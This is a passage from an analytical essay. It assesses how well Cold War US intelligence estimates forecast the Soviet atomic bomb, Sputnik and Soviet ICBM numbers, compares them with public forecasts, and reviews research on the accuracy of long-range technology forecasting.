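| There will be fewer breakthroughs than in the West | 67.5% | Unclear: nobody had defined or counted them | – |

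The five forecasts with clear outcomes have an average Brier score of 0.155, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But most of them predicted that things would carry on as they were. The one clear failure was a forecast that political interference would keep declining, as it had since Stalin's death. The 1956 estimate cited the demotion of Trofim Lysenko, a biologist whose false theory of heredity had become official doctrine, but the trend reversed and by 1959 Lysenko was back in favour.

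The forecast about breakthroughs is the hardest to score. Counting it as correct would improve the average to 0.147, while counting it as wrong would worsen it to 0.205. The forecast was about the number of breakthroughs, so Sputnik alone doesn't prove it wrong. The West could have had more breakthroughs even though it missed the most famous one. The analysts also wrote that the best Soviet scientists had a similar potential for "wholly new discoveries". Even so, the forecast could have left a White House reader less prepared for a spectacular Soviet success. Abbot Smith's worry about sentence-by-sentence audits applies here too.

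Reviewers in a 1959 validity study excused this estimate for failing to predict specific developments, adding that the omissions "in no way affected" the validity of its main judgements. This is partly fair, because the estimate surveyed an entire country's science and should not be expected to list every invention. But policymakers have to prepare for particular machines, and reviewers who excuse missing them are left grading mostly broad statements that are hard to get wrong.

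The agencies predicted specific developments. In the 1959 estimate, they expected the Soviet Union to achieve manned space flight "within the next few years", and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961. They also wrote that the Soviet Union "may" be first to control nuclear fusion. Soviet physicists led the world in fusion research by the late 1960s, but nobody had built a reactor that produced more energy than it used. Because of the word "may", no outcome could have proved this forecast wrong.

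### Looking back at twenty-year forecasts

Most of these forecasts looked only a few years ahead. Governments also want to know what will exist in twenty or thirty years, because a new aircraft or submarine can take that long to develop and then stay in service for decades. *Limits of Prediction* (2019), an analyst's essay in a CIA journal, argues from experience rather than measurement that over long periods, or when something wholly new is coming, "even the most seasoned analyst regresses to throwing darts".

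Researchers who checked old technology forecasts have found somewhat better results. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory studied forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They asked experts to assess the forecasts using open literature, and judged overall accuracy to be quite high. Forecasts about collecting and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about physical effects, such as new kinds of weapon or armour.

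In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) reported that fewer than half had arrived on time, but that about 80% of the forecasts on computing and communications were correct. Those forecasts may have been more accurate because computer chips improved at a steady rate for decades, which made it unusually safe to extrapolate.

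The study with the most bearing on government forecasts is *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), by Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and colleagues at the Tauri Group, a consultancy that had reviewed past technology forecasts for the Pentagon. They compared nine features of forecasts and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods, such as extrapolating a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen at all, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

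Forecasts from government documents had similar success rates to those from other sources, but needed more interpretation to score. This is some evidence that governments don't generally forecast better. It doesn't test whether secret information helps, because published government forecasts are far easier to collect than classified ones, and the documents did not all cover the same technologies.

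These studies share a weakness in that someone has to decide decades later what a vague forecast meant. Suppose someone forecast in 1995 that soldiers would have "widespread access to robotic support" by 2020. An assessor who knows that armies now use thousands of small drones may count it as correct, while one who pictures a robot carrying a rifle may not. Agreement between assessors doesn't fully solve the problem, because they all know what happened and may all read the forecast generously. The forecasts also rarely included probabilities, so a confident mistake counts no more than a cautious one.

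The definition of success can also distort comparisons between short-range and long-range forecasts. If a study counts a forecast as correct when the event happens within 30% of the predicted time, a two-year forecast has a window of about 14 months, while a twenty-year forecast has a window of 12 years. This would make long-range forecasts look too accurate by comparison.

Luke Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that the literature could support few firm conclusions. Among other problems, most studies lacked a simple baseline to compare the forecasts with. A 2022 tournament shows why baselines matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong...* reports that superforecasters and specialists both beat members of the public on questions about global risks, but the typical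 individual failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts.

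## Did secret estimates foresee the Soviet atomic bomb and Sputnik?

None of those studies put the same question to cleared analysts and to outsiders, but enough dated forecasts from both groups survive to compare them on two early Cold War events. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 and launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Both events shocked the American public. The CIA's best guess for the date of the bomb was almost four years too late, but its forecasts for the satellite were roughly right.

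### When would the Soviet Union have the bomb?

The US-led Manhattan Project had produced atomic bombs by the summer of 1945, and American officials then wanted to know how long their country would be the only one to have them. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects answers that range from two years to never. Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) traces the secret American estimates, which the Office of Reports and Estimates wrote for the CIA and, before 1947, for the CIA's predecessor. Most of the forecasts in the table come from these two accounts.

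| Date | Forecaster | Secret or public | First Soviet bomb | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | secret | in 7–10 years | 3–6 |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | public | in 6 years | about 2 |
| November 1945 | Groves | public | in 15–20 years, if built in complete secrecy | 11–16 |
| 1946 | Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, physicists | public | in about 5 years | about 2 |
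| October 1946 | CIA's predecessor | secret | 1950–1953 | up to 4 |
| December 1947 | CIA | secret | doubtful before 1953 | over 3 |
| July 1948 | CIA | secret | probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | almost 4 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | secret | January 1951 | over 1 |
| November 1948 | William Laurence, journalist | public | in about 4 years | about 3 |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | secret | probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | almost 4 |
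| **29 August 1949** | | | **first test** | |

A few outsiders expected a Soviet bomb too early. Soon after the war, Time's *international heads up* predicted that the American advantage would last no more than two or three years, and in December 1945 Senator Arthur Vandenberg thought the Soviet Union might need only two years to build a bomb.

In 1946 the secret and public forecasts were almost the same. The CIA's predecessor gave a range with a midpoint at about the start of 1952, within a year of Seitz and Bethe's date. Over the next two years American analysts gathered more evidence and moved their best guess to mid-1953, further from the actual date. Burr (2009) found that a CIA paper of 20 September 1949 still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, although on 3 September an American aircraft had picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test.

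The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that October that the error was only "a few months". This is roughly true of the earliest date, mid-1950, but not of the most probable one, which a senator then read out to him. Giving two dates lets a forecaster choose afterwards which one to defend. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), Hillenkoetter had told President Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was even "remotely possible". Taken literally, this implies a near-zero chance of a test before September 1949, which gives a Brier score close to 1, the worst possible.

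Secret sources were much better at establishing what had happened than at forecasting it. The aircraft's filters caught debris five days after the explosion, and analysts soon dated the test to between 26 and 29 August and worked out that the bomb used plutonium. The public knew nothing until Truman announced the test on 23 September.

### Did people with more secrets forecast worse?

In Gordin's account, people with more access to secret information tended to give later dates, and the less informed guesses were closer. Groves is the best example. He knew more about the Manhattan Project than anyone, and he expected other countries to need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb. He gave his reasons in the hearings of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945). The plutonium works at Hanford had needed more than 10,000 subcontractors, and some of the techniques had taken American industry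 over 18 months to learn. When the chairman pressed him, Groves agreed that his estimate was a guess and added that the true figure might be 40 to 50 years.

Seitz and Bethe published their forecast in *One World or None*, a one-dollar Federation of American Scientists paperback that sold a hundred thousand copies (Federation of American Scientists, 2007). They weighed each country's motives, scientific talent, industry, starting point and access to uranium. Time's *World War III Preview* took their conclusion to mean that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years without stealing anything, because there was no essential secret. Many Manhattan Project physicists had met leading Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them just as able.

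But Bethe had run the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb. Although his essay was public and readers could follow its reasoning, he knew far more about building a bomb than an ordinary outsider. The truly open forecasters did not do especially well. The forecast by Laurence, who had been the project's official reporter, was three years late. The British committee used secret information and gave the most accurate date in the table, though January 1951 may have been the earliest date it thought possible rather than the most likely one.

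Profession may explain the pattern better than access to secret information does. Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, thought the hard part of making a bomb was industry and logistics, while the physicists thought it was the physics. Interests may have mattered too. Gordin notes that the Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, favoured forecasts of an early Soviet bomb, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, favoured forecasts of a later one.

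He also doubts that the physicists reached the right forecast for the right reasons. The obstacles Groves named, such as scarce uranium and wrecked industry, did slow the Soviet programme most. Hardly anyone allowed for Stalin's willingness to overcome them by starving the civilian economy, stripping factories from Eastern Europe and using terror.

### How true secrets pointed to the wrong date

Secret information about uranium misled analysts most. Groves had arranged for the United States and Britain to buy 97% of the world's known supply, much of it from the Belgian Congo, and few people outside government knew. The best American-controlled ore was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%. Analysts inferred that a shortage would hold the Soviet Union back.

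The 97% figure was accurate, but only as a share of *known* uranium. Hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war, because it was used mainly as a yellow pigment. The CIA took its figures for Soviet reserves from pre-war geological surveys and had no direct evidence of the deposits that the Soviet Union was already mining in the Urals.

They did have excellent indirect evidence. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a factory in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the factory had begun making very pure metallic calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of that purity was to extract uranium metal from its ore. Later in 1947 the agency obtained shipping papers for three railway wagons bound for a known uranium plant near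 Moscow, and tests on samples confirmed that the calcium was suitable.

The shipments implied that Soviet plants could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 analysts calculated that this would supply two large plutonium reactors. They rejected the idea because they estimated that the Soviet Union had only about 500 tons of uranium oxide in stock and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground, less than four years' supply at that rate. They trusted an incorrect figure from geologists over a correct report from a spy. Steury suggests that many of the analysts were scientists who trusted hard data over human sources.

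A year later the CIA told Truman that its estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low. It raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviet Union might have by 1955, but did not change its predicted date for the first one.

The analysts also had good information about heavy water. A reactor that turns uranium into plutonium needs something to slow its neutrons, usually heavy water or very pure graphite. According to the State Department note that accompanied the estimate of 1 July 1949, the estimate was the first to rest on reliable intelligence rather than educated guesses, namely "definite proof" of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water. The note's author reasoned that if Soviet reactors used only heavy water, they could not produce enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951.

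The programme was real, but the first Soviet bomb didn't depend on it. Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that the bomb's plutonium came from a graphite reactor in the Urals, and that the programme's scientific head had told Stalin in 1946 that this design would be quicker. American analysts had not heard even a rumour of Soviet graphite production, but they did not rule it out, so they kept mid-1950 as the earliest date. They also had evidence of a completed plant that appeared to be for extracting plutonium. The note's author suggested that the Soviet Union might have built the plant before it had any plutonium to extract.

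The CIA did not know that Soviet spies had been inside the Manhattan Project, and it assumed that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from spying. It still held this view in July 1950, months after a British court had jailed the physicist Klaus Fuchs for passing on atomic secrets. Burr estimates that the spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* gave a close official estimate in 1946, that disclosing certain information might shorten a five-year effort by up to a year. Groves had told the senators that a country could build a bomb in five to seven years if it had a great deal of American and other foreign help, and the spies had supplied some of that help.

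Spying explains only part of the error. Without it, the Soviet test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951, so Seitz and Bethe would have been almost exactly right and the CIA's estimate would still have been two or three years too late. Oleynikov (2000) concludes that German scientists also sped up the work, but that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without them.

Steury also blames analysts for using the American programme as a timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviet Union had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The Americans had tested a bomb two years and seven months after that, so the analysts gave January 1950 as the absolute earliest date. This method was better than Steury allows. The first Soviet reactor had actually started on 25 December 1946, and adding the American interval to that date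 gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the test. The analysts were wrong by six months about a present fact, and then treated the resulting date as a worst case rather than as their forecast. (One match could be luck. Britain took about five years to get from its first reactor to its first test.)

More analysts would not have helped much, because those already working on the problem shared a mistake about uranium, which counts as bias rather than noise in the BIN model. The Americans had worked out their figures for Soviet mining with the British, and the Atomic Energy Commission and the intelligence branches of the State, Army and Air Force departments all endorsed the 1948 estimate.

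More attention to the Soviet bomb would have helped. The Office of Reports and Estimates wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to it. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes how the United States dismantled its wartime atomic intelligence organisation and was slow to rebuild it because officials assumed they had years to spare. Forecasts that dated the bomb too late therefore made it less urgent to get better ones.

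### Sputnik: a public promise

In October 1954, scientists from many countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Rome and called for satellite launches during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme planned for July 1957 to December 1958. In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite, and the Soviet Union soon announced its own plan. Anyone who read a newspaper could therefore know that both countries planned to put a satellite in orbit within those 18 months.

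The table compares this public information with the secret forecasts. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley 2017) gives the most complete account of those forecasts. The June 1957 entry comes from the CIA's introduction to a collection of its Sputnik documents.

| Date | Secret forecast | Public statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | | Soviet Union will launch during the Geophysical Year |
| December 1955 | NIE: could orbit a simple satellite by 1958 | |
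| January 1956 | CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence: late 1956 or early 1957, if the Soviet Union spares no cost or effort | |
| March 1957 | NIE: able to orbit a satellite in 1957 | |
| June 1957 | Office of Scientific Intelligence: launch imminent | Soviet scientist, that summer: "in the next few months" |
| July 1957 | CIA director: too little evidence to state a probability | |
| **4 October 1957** | **Sputnik in orbit** | **Sputnik in orbit** |

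The National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) were good forecasts of what the Soviet Union could do. The January 1956 forecast for a Soviet satellite was too early, but it applied only if the Soviets made an all-out effort. By October 1956 the forecast date was early 1957, and the range in the March 1957 estimate covered all of 1957.

The word "imminent" is harder to accept. The CIA titled its weekly summary of 27 June 1957 "Soviet Preparations for Early Launching of an Earth Satellite", but according to Ryan and Keeley it hedged in the text and added that recent official Soviet statements contained nothing new. A week later Allen Dulles, the agency's director, told the Defense Department that information on the timing was "very sketchy". On 30 September, four days before the launch, the CIA circulated a Soviet scientist's remark that the satellite was still undergoing tests, which made the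 launch sound some way off.

The agencies also had not explicitly predicted a launch. A 1958 CIA review observed that the staff had been very proud of the estimate, although it gave only the date by which the Soviet Union *could* launch a satellite. The same weakness makes many of Smith's weapons forecasts hard to prove wrong. The March estimate did go beyond capability, adding that the Soviet Union would "probably make a major effort" to be first.

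### How much did the secrets add?

Much of the evidence about the Soviet satellite was public. The first CIA article on the subject, in April 1955, reported a Soviet announcement that six scientists had joined a commission on space travel. A briefing in May 1956 relied on a list of Soviet statements, some secret and some unclassified. When Soviet delegates at a 1956 conference were asked about a launch date, they replied that American radar would spot the satellite within minutes. In June 1957 the Soviet magazine *Radio* told amateurs how to pick up the satellite's signals.

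The public schedule provides a baseline. An outsider in March 1957 who trusted the Soviet promise and thought a launch equally likely in each of the 18 months would have seen a one in three chance of a launch by the end of 1957, for a Brier score of 0.44. A generous reader of the March estimate might have taken its "probably" to mean a 67.5% chance of a launch that year, which earns a better score of 0.11. On that reading, the estimate was more useful than the public schedule, but this doesn't show that secret sources were the reason. The CIA's own post-mortem found that the estimate had rested "more on educated guesses than on hard facts".

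In April 1957 analysts obtained firmer evidence about Soviet launch preparations, and in May Dulles showed President Eisenhower U-2 spy plane photographs of a second rocket site, at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Analysts had expected the satellite to go up from the older site, Kapustin Yar. The photographs corrected that mistake but couldn't show whether the next rocket would carry a satellite or test a missile. When the Soviet news agency announced a successful intercontinental missile flight in August, the CIA could neither confirm nor deny it.

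The most precise forecast came from a Soviet scientist who, according to a CIA report of 17 July, told another scientist that the launch would be in September or October. Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, recalled years later that her unit had narrowed this to between 20 September and 4 October. She tried to persuade Colonel Jack White, who headed the agency's missile analysis, to pass the forecast on to policymakers. He refused because it came from the Soviets and he didn't believe anything they said. Page bet him a case of champagne that the launch would happen, and won.

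Page dated this information to May 1957, but Ryan and Keeley found no report of it earlier than the July one, so she may have remembered it as earlier than it was. White had reason to be suspicious. In November 1947 the Soviet foreign minister had hinted that his country already knew the secret of the atomic bomb, almost two years before it tested one. In April 1956 the satellite programme's best-known scientist had said that it might miss the Geophysical Year, and CIA analysts couldn't tell whether he really doubted it would be ready or was trying to slow the Americans down. A forecaster who believed Soviet statements would have predicted the bomb too early and Sputnik at about the right time.

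There seems to be no dated forecast by an independent Western specialist that can be compared with the estimates the way Seitz and Bethe's can. The best public forecasts came from Soviet scientists, who had inside knowledge and chose to share it.

### Why the public was surprised and the White House was not

Eisenhower had heard repeatedly about Soviet satellite plans since 1955 but had decided not to race. In 1955 his administration chose the Navy's Vanguard project, which would not be ready before 1958, over an Army offer to launch a year sooner with an existing rocket. Vanguard would carry better instruments and stay separate from secret missile work. CIA officials and Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's advisers, warned that whoever came second would lose prestige. Eisenhower accepted the forecast of a Soviet launch but disagreed with them about how much it would matter.

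The Soviet announcements were public, but few people seem to have taken them seriously. Most people did not have the evidence that made them credible, such as the photographs of Soviet rocket sites. Only a few senior members of Congress had received briefings on the satellite, and one congressman who was probably not among them accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch". Eisenhower said that Sputnik did not worry him "one iota", but many people didn't believe him because he would not reveal the intelligence behind his confidence. Fears of a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles, grew quickly.

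The account of Sputnik as an intelligence success comes largely from the CIA. Ryan and Keeley wrote for the agency's journal, and their article accompanied a release of documents on the launch's sixtieth anniversary. In CIA's *Sputnik* (2017), then director Mike Pompeo said that the launch had stunned the public "but not America's leaders". Two of Eisenhower's aides later said much the same, though they too had a reputation to protect. The declassified estimates support the central claim, and Ryan and Keeley include plenty that is unflattering, such as the hedged reports of June and July. But they were writing about warnings of a satellite, so they had no reason to mention NIE 11-6-56, in which the agencies expected fewer breakthroughs from the Soviet bloc than from the West. The agencies agreed on that estimate three days after a senior CIA scientist wrote that the Soviet Union would try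 to be first into orbit.

### Learning from famous cases

The Soviet bomb shows that accurate secret information can make a forecast worse. The evidence about heavy water was correct, but it suggested too late a date because analysts didn't know about the graphite. Even ten such examples couldn't show how often this happens if they were chosen because they are famous.

An unexpected event attracts more attention than a predicted event that never happens. Suppose an agency forecasts the progress of 100 foreign projects and makes 20 serious errors. Ten machines appear years before the forecast date, and ten that it expected never appear. The early arrivals lead to headlines, inquiries and books, while hardly anyone notices the missing machines. A reader of those books would conclude that the agency usually fails and always underestimates its rivals, even though it was right about 80 projects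 and half its errors were overestimates. In Smith's list of Soviet weapons, most of the wrong estimates gave dates that were too early, which suggests that the atomic bomb may be a misleading example in the same way.

Open forecasts have also been selected in hindsight. Seitz and Bethe's essay looks impressive partly because historians can now pick it out from dozens of guesses. In 1948 a reader had no obvious reason to prefer it to the opinion of Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who had directed the project's Chicago laboratory. Compton thought the Soviet Union would need at least four more years and wouldn't have been surprised if it took until 1970.

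The record looks better when less notorious cases are included. Houghton describes how an intelligence team under Groves discovered in 1944 that Germany would not have an atomic bomb in time to affect the war. American officials announced China's first nuclear test a few weeks before it took place in 1964. But the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, was another shock. The successes mostly involved something nearly finished that the agencies could observe, such as captured laboratories or a test site. Secret information should help most in such cases. However, these cases are also ones that historians happened to remember.

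A fair sample would start from a list of everything the agencies forecast in a given year, regardless of how those forecasts turned out. Nicholas Miller's set of 199 judgements on nuclear proliferation is much closer to this than any two famous cases, but it includes no open forecasts of the same events for comparison.

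## Why did secret forecasts of Soviet missile numbers go wrong?

Between 1957 and 1961, American intelligence agencies repeatedly forecast how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union would have ready to fire at the United States. Democrats attacked President Eisenhower over the supposed "missile gap" before the 1960 election. The forecasts are a good test of whether secret information improves forecasting, because the agencies gained much more of it partway through, when satellites began to photograph Soviet territory, while the forecasters and the question hardly changed.

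### Forecasts and launchers

Each National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) gave the agencies' agreed forecast in the main text and any dissents in footnotes. From 1960 the forecasts counted launchers rather than missiles. The December 1957 forecast below comes from Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. Most of the other forecasts, and the actual numbers, come from Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection that reprints an internal history by two agency analysts and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan.

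| Date of estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 | Air Force, mid-1963 | Army and Navy, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | – | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | 640 | – |
| August 1960 | – | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 | 250 | – |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **91** | | |

(The figure of 400 was the CIA director's choice, because the agencies could not agree on a main forecast in August 1960. The 10–25 launchers were a count for September 1961.)

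Even the low end of the February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was 35 times the actual number of Soviet missiles. A 1968 internal review, included in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), concluded that the estimates had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet programme.

Earlier forecasts had been better. Garthoff found that the NIEs from October 1954 to March 1957 put the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After the first Soviet ICBM test and Sputnik, the agencies moved the date up to 1958 or 1959. CIA's *Validity Study and Post Mortem on NIE 11-4-57* (January 1958) then listed the old date among the apparent errors of a 1956 estimate because it disagreed with the latest forecast.

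Another group of reviewers had warned that agreement between old and new estimates did not prove the old ones right. The Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Validity Study of NIE 11-6-54* (March 1957) assessed missile estimates from 1954 and 1955. The reviewers found that firm evidence was "extremely meager" but still judged the findings "basically sound". They rated the forecasts for anti-aircraft and air-launched missiles as generally valid, but couldn't evaluate those for submarine missiles. On ballistic missiles with ranges of up to 900 nautical miles, they thought the agencies had been right about what the Soviet Union could develop but wrong about what it intended to develop. The agencies soon made the same kind of mistake about ICBMs.

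### How the agencies arrived at their numbers

The agencies often assumed that the Soviet Union would build as many missiles as it could. The encyclopedia article *Missile gap* quotes an August 1958 estimate that the country had "the technical and industrial capability" to have 100 ICBMs in operation in 1960. Such an upper limit is a good forecast only if the country's leaders want as many missiles as possible as soon as possible. Garthoff explains that analysts leaned towards the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance.

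By January 1960 the Secretary of Defense was telling Congress that the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do. But analysts had little evidence of its intentions either. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the Office of the Historian's text of the August 1960 estimate, acknowledges that they lacked enough direct evidence to establish the size of the missile programme. They calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to attack American bomber bases, but the answer depended too much on their assumptions, so they set out three "illustrative" programmes instead. Each agency then chose the one it found most likely.

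Forecasters also inferred missile production from factory capacity, a method that had already failed with bombers. Kaplan describes how Air Force analysts estimated the floor space of a Moscow bomber factory, assumed it ran two shifts and became steadily more efficient, and concluded that the Soviet Union could have about 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s. CIA economists instead looked at the bombers' tail numbers. They found some ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force assumed, so output was about half the official estimate.

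According to Kaplan, the Air Force then replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" in its forecast and kept the figure of 500. The February 1960 estimate was again based on capacity. Its low forecast assumed one missile factory and its high forecast assumed two. But Soviet leaders had decided to build very few of their first ICBM, a huge rocket that needed elaborate launch facilities, and to wait for a smaller one.

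Soviet deception also made the forecasts less accurate. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. Analysts had been too sceptical of earlier Soviet claims about the atomic bomb, but the CIA accepted this claim as fact in a paper that June.

The armed services had an interest in what the forecasts said. Steury (1996), in the introduction to a CIA collection of these estimates, notes that they bore directly on which weapons the United States would buy. A forecast of a large Soviet missile force strengthened the Air Force's case for more bombers and missiles, and the Air Force's forecasts were the highest. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made the lowest forecasts.

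The Army and Navy forecasts were closest to the truth, but that doesn't show that they analysed the evidence better. Kaplan reports that the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. A forecaster who always gives low numbers will be close whenever the true number is low. Budget interests can't explain the whole error either, because the CIA had no missiles to buy and its forecasts were also several times too high.

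Sherman Kent, whose office produced the estimates, wrote in a draft briefing of February 1961 that the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that his office would prefer to "pass over it completely". The office still gave figures because the missiles were too important to leave out.

### What should analysts have made of finding nothing?

By April 1960 a working group had evaluated about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only one, the main test range, and classed four others as possible. The Air Force said the agencies were missing the evidence, and its bomber command suggested that the missiles were hidden in barns and monasteries. The Army's intelligence chief replied in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate that discounting negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

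A rough calculation supports the Army. At eight launchers per site, the number the agencies later used, the Soviets would have needed 20 sites to have 160 launchers by mid-1961, and would have had to begin work on them by about the start of 1960. Suppose analysts thought 20 sites and two sites equally likely, and had a one in ten chance of finding any particular site. They would have a 12% chance of finding none if there were 20 (0.9²⁰) and an 81% chance if there were two (0.9²). Finding none should therefore cut the probability of 20 sites from 50% to 13%.

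The one-in-ten chance is invented, and the calculation assumes that finding each site is independent of finding the others. If spy planes had missed whole regions where the sites were concentrated, finding nothing would be much weaker evidence. Settling the dispute required looking at more of the country.

### What the satellites changed

In August 1960 a satellite from the secret CORONA programme returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. The images were less detailed but covered far more ground. The September 1961 estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), reported good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to contain ICBMs. Many suspected sites turned out not to be missile sites, and two of the five confirmed or possible missile sites were in places analysts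 had never suspected.

The estimates of June and September 1961 come close to a natural experiment on the value of satellite photographs, because the same agencies answered the same question three months apart. The midpoint of their forecast for mid-1963 fell from 225 launchers to 100. The actual number was 91, so the error shrank from 134 launchers to nine. The comparison may understate the photographs' value, because the June forecast had already made some use of them.

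Analysts had other new evidence besides the photographs. Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the CIA and Britain, reported in spring 1961 that Khrushchev's ICBM force was practically non-existent. Analysts had also detected tests of a new missile, which helped to explain why the Soviet Union had built so few of the old one. The improvement therefore shows the value of better secret collection in general, but we can't tell how much of it came from satellites alone.

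Air Force intelligence was part of the same process but still forecast 250 launchers for mid-1963, nearly three times the actual number. Its June forecast had been 550, so new information reduced the error even for the agency most attached to a high number.

### Did forecasts several years ahead improve too?

The agencies could now count existing launchers well and see new ones under construction. Garthoff found that the October 1963 estimate was accurate for the next two years. Forecasts further ahead were much too low.

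| Date of estimate | Year forecast | Forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

(An increase from 858 to 1,371 within a year looks suspiciously large, so one of Garthoff's counts may be wrong. Both are still above the forecasts.)

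In August 1960 the CIA director's forecast for a date three years away was too high by a factor of 4.4. The midpoint of the 1964 forecast, for a date almost six years away, was too low by a factor of 2.5. The proportional error in long-range forecasts had shrunk, but much less than the error in counts of existing launchers. In 1964 the Air Force again dissented with a higher forecast, of 600 to 900. This time it was closer than the other agencies, because the Soviet Union was now building the large forces that the Air Force tended to expect.

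Secret information could help less with the later forecasts. The Soviets had secretly decided in about 1958 to build only a few of the first ICBMs, so there was already a decision to discover when the agencies made their worst overestimates of 1960. But the size of the 1970 force was still undecided. In September 1961 the agencies saw "a good chance" that Soviet leaders had not yet decided on their goals for the period to 1966, and they gave no figure beyond mid-1963. They were right to be cautious, and might have been wise to stay cautious in later estimates.

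### Did overestimates give way to underestimates?

The agencies, embarrassed by the missile gap, went from overestimating Soviet ICBM numbers to underestimating them. This is often said of their Soviet forecasts in general, but other weapons don't fit the pattern.

The agencies overestimated some Soviet weapons while underestimating others. In February 1960, when they were forecasting far too many ICBMs, they were forecasting far too few medium-range missiles. They expected 250 medium-range launchers by mid-1961 and no growth after that, but the Soviet Union had 709 by mid-1964. In the 1950s, they had forecast 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 equipped as tankers. They had also forecast about 700 medium jet bombers, but it had more than twice as many by 1960. In the late 1960s, while they were underestimating ICBMs, they thought the Soviet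 Union might deploy up to 7,000 anti-missile launchers. When a treaty restricted such defences in 1972, it had built a system only around Moscow.

Garthoff argues that the forecasts went wrong because analysts assumed Soviet planners shared American priorities. Americans cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean. Soviet leaders also had to worry about American and allied nuclear forces just outside their borders, and needed shorter-range weapons to attack them. This explains the errors about bombers and medium-range missiles better than a shift from alarm to complacency does.

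Garthoff also criticises analysts for treating Soviet plans as fixed, when those plans partly depended on what the United States did. Fear of a missile gap encouraged the United States to build more missiles, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to build more of its own. Forecasters in 1965 assumed that Soviet leaders would be satisfied with enough missiles to deter an attack. In 1966 they assumed that the Soviet Union would avoid a build-up so large that the United States would respond by outbuilding it. Garthoff doesn't estimate how much of the growth was a reaction to American decisions, which would be hard without Soviet records. The final total of 1,601 did depend on both countries, because a 1972 arms control agreement capped the force.

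### Did outsiders do any better?

The best-known public critics mostly repeated the most pessimistic secret figures. Kaplan writes that Senator Stuart Symington and other Democrats heard only the Air Force's estimates and didn't know about the U-2 flights or the disagreements between agencies. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors such as RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. RAND's strategists thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by only 150 or 250 missiles, because they didn't know that some agencies were predicting 50.

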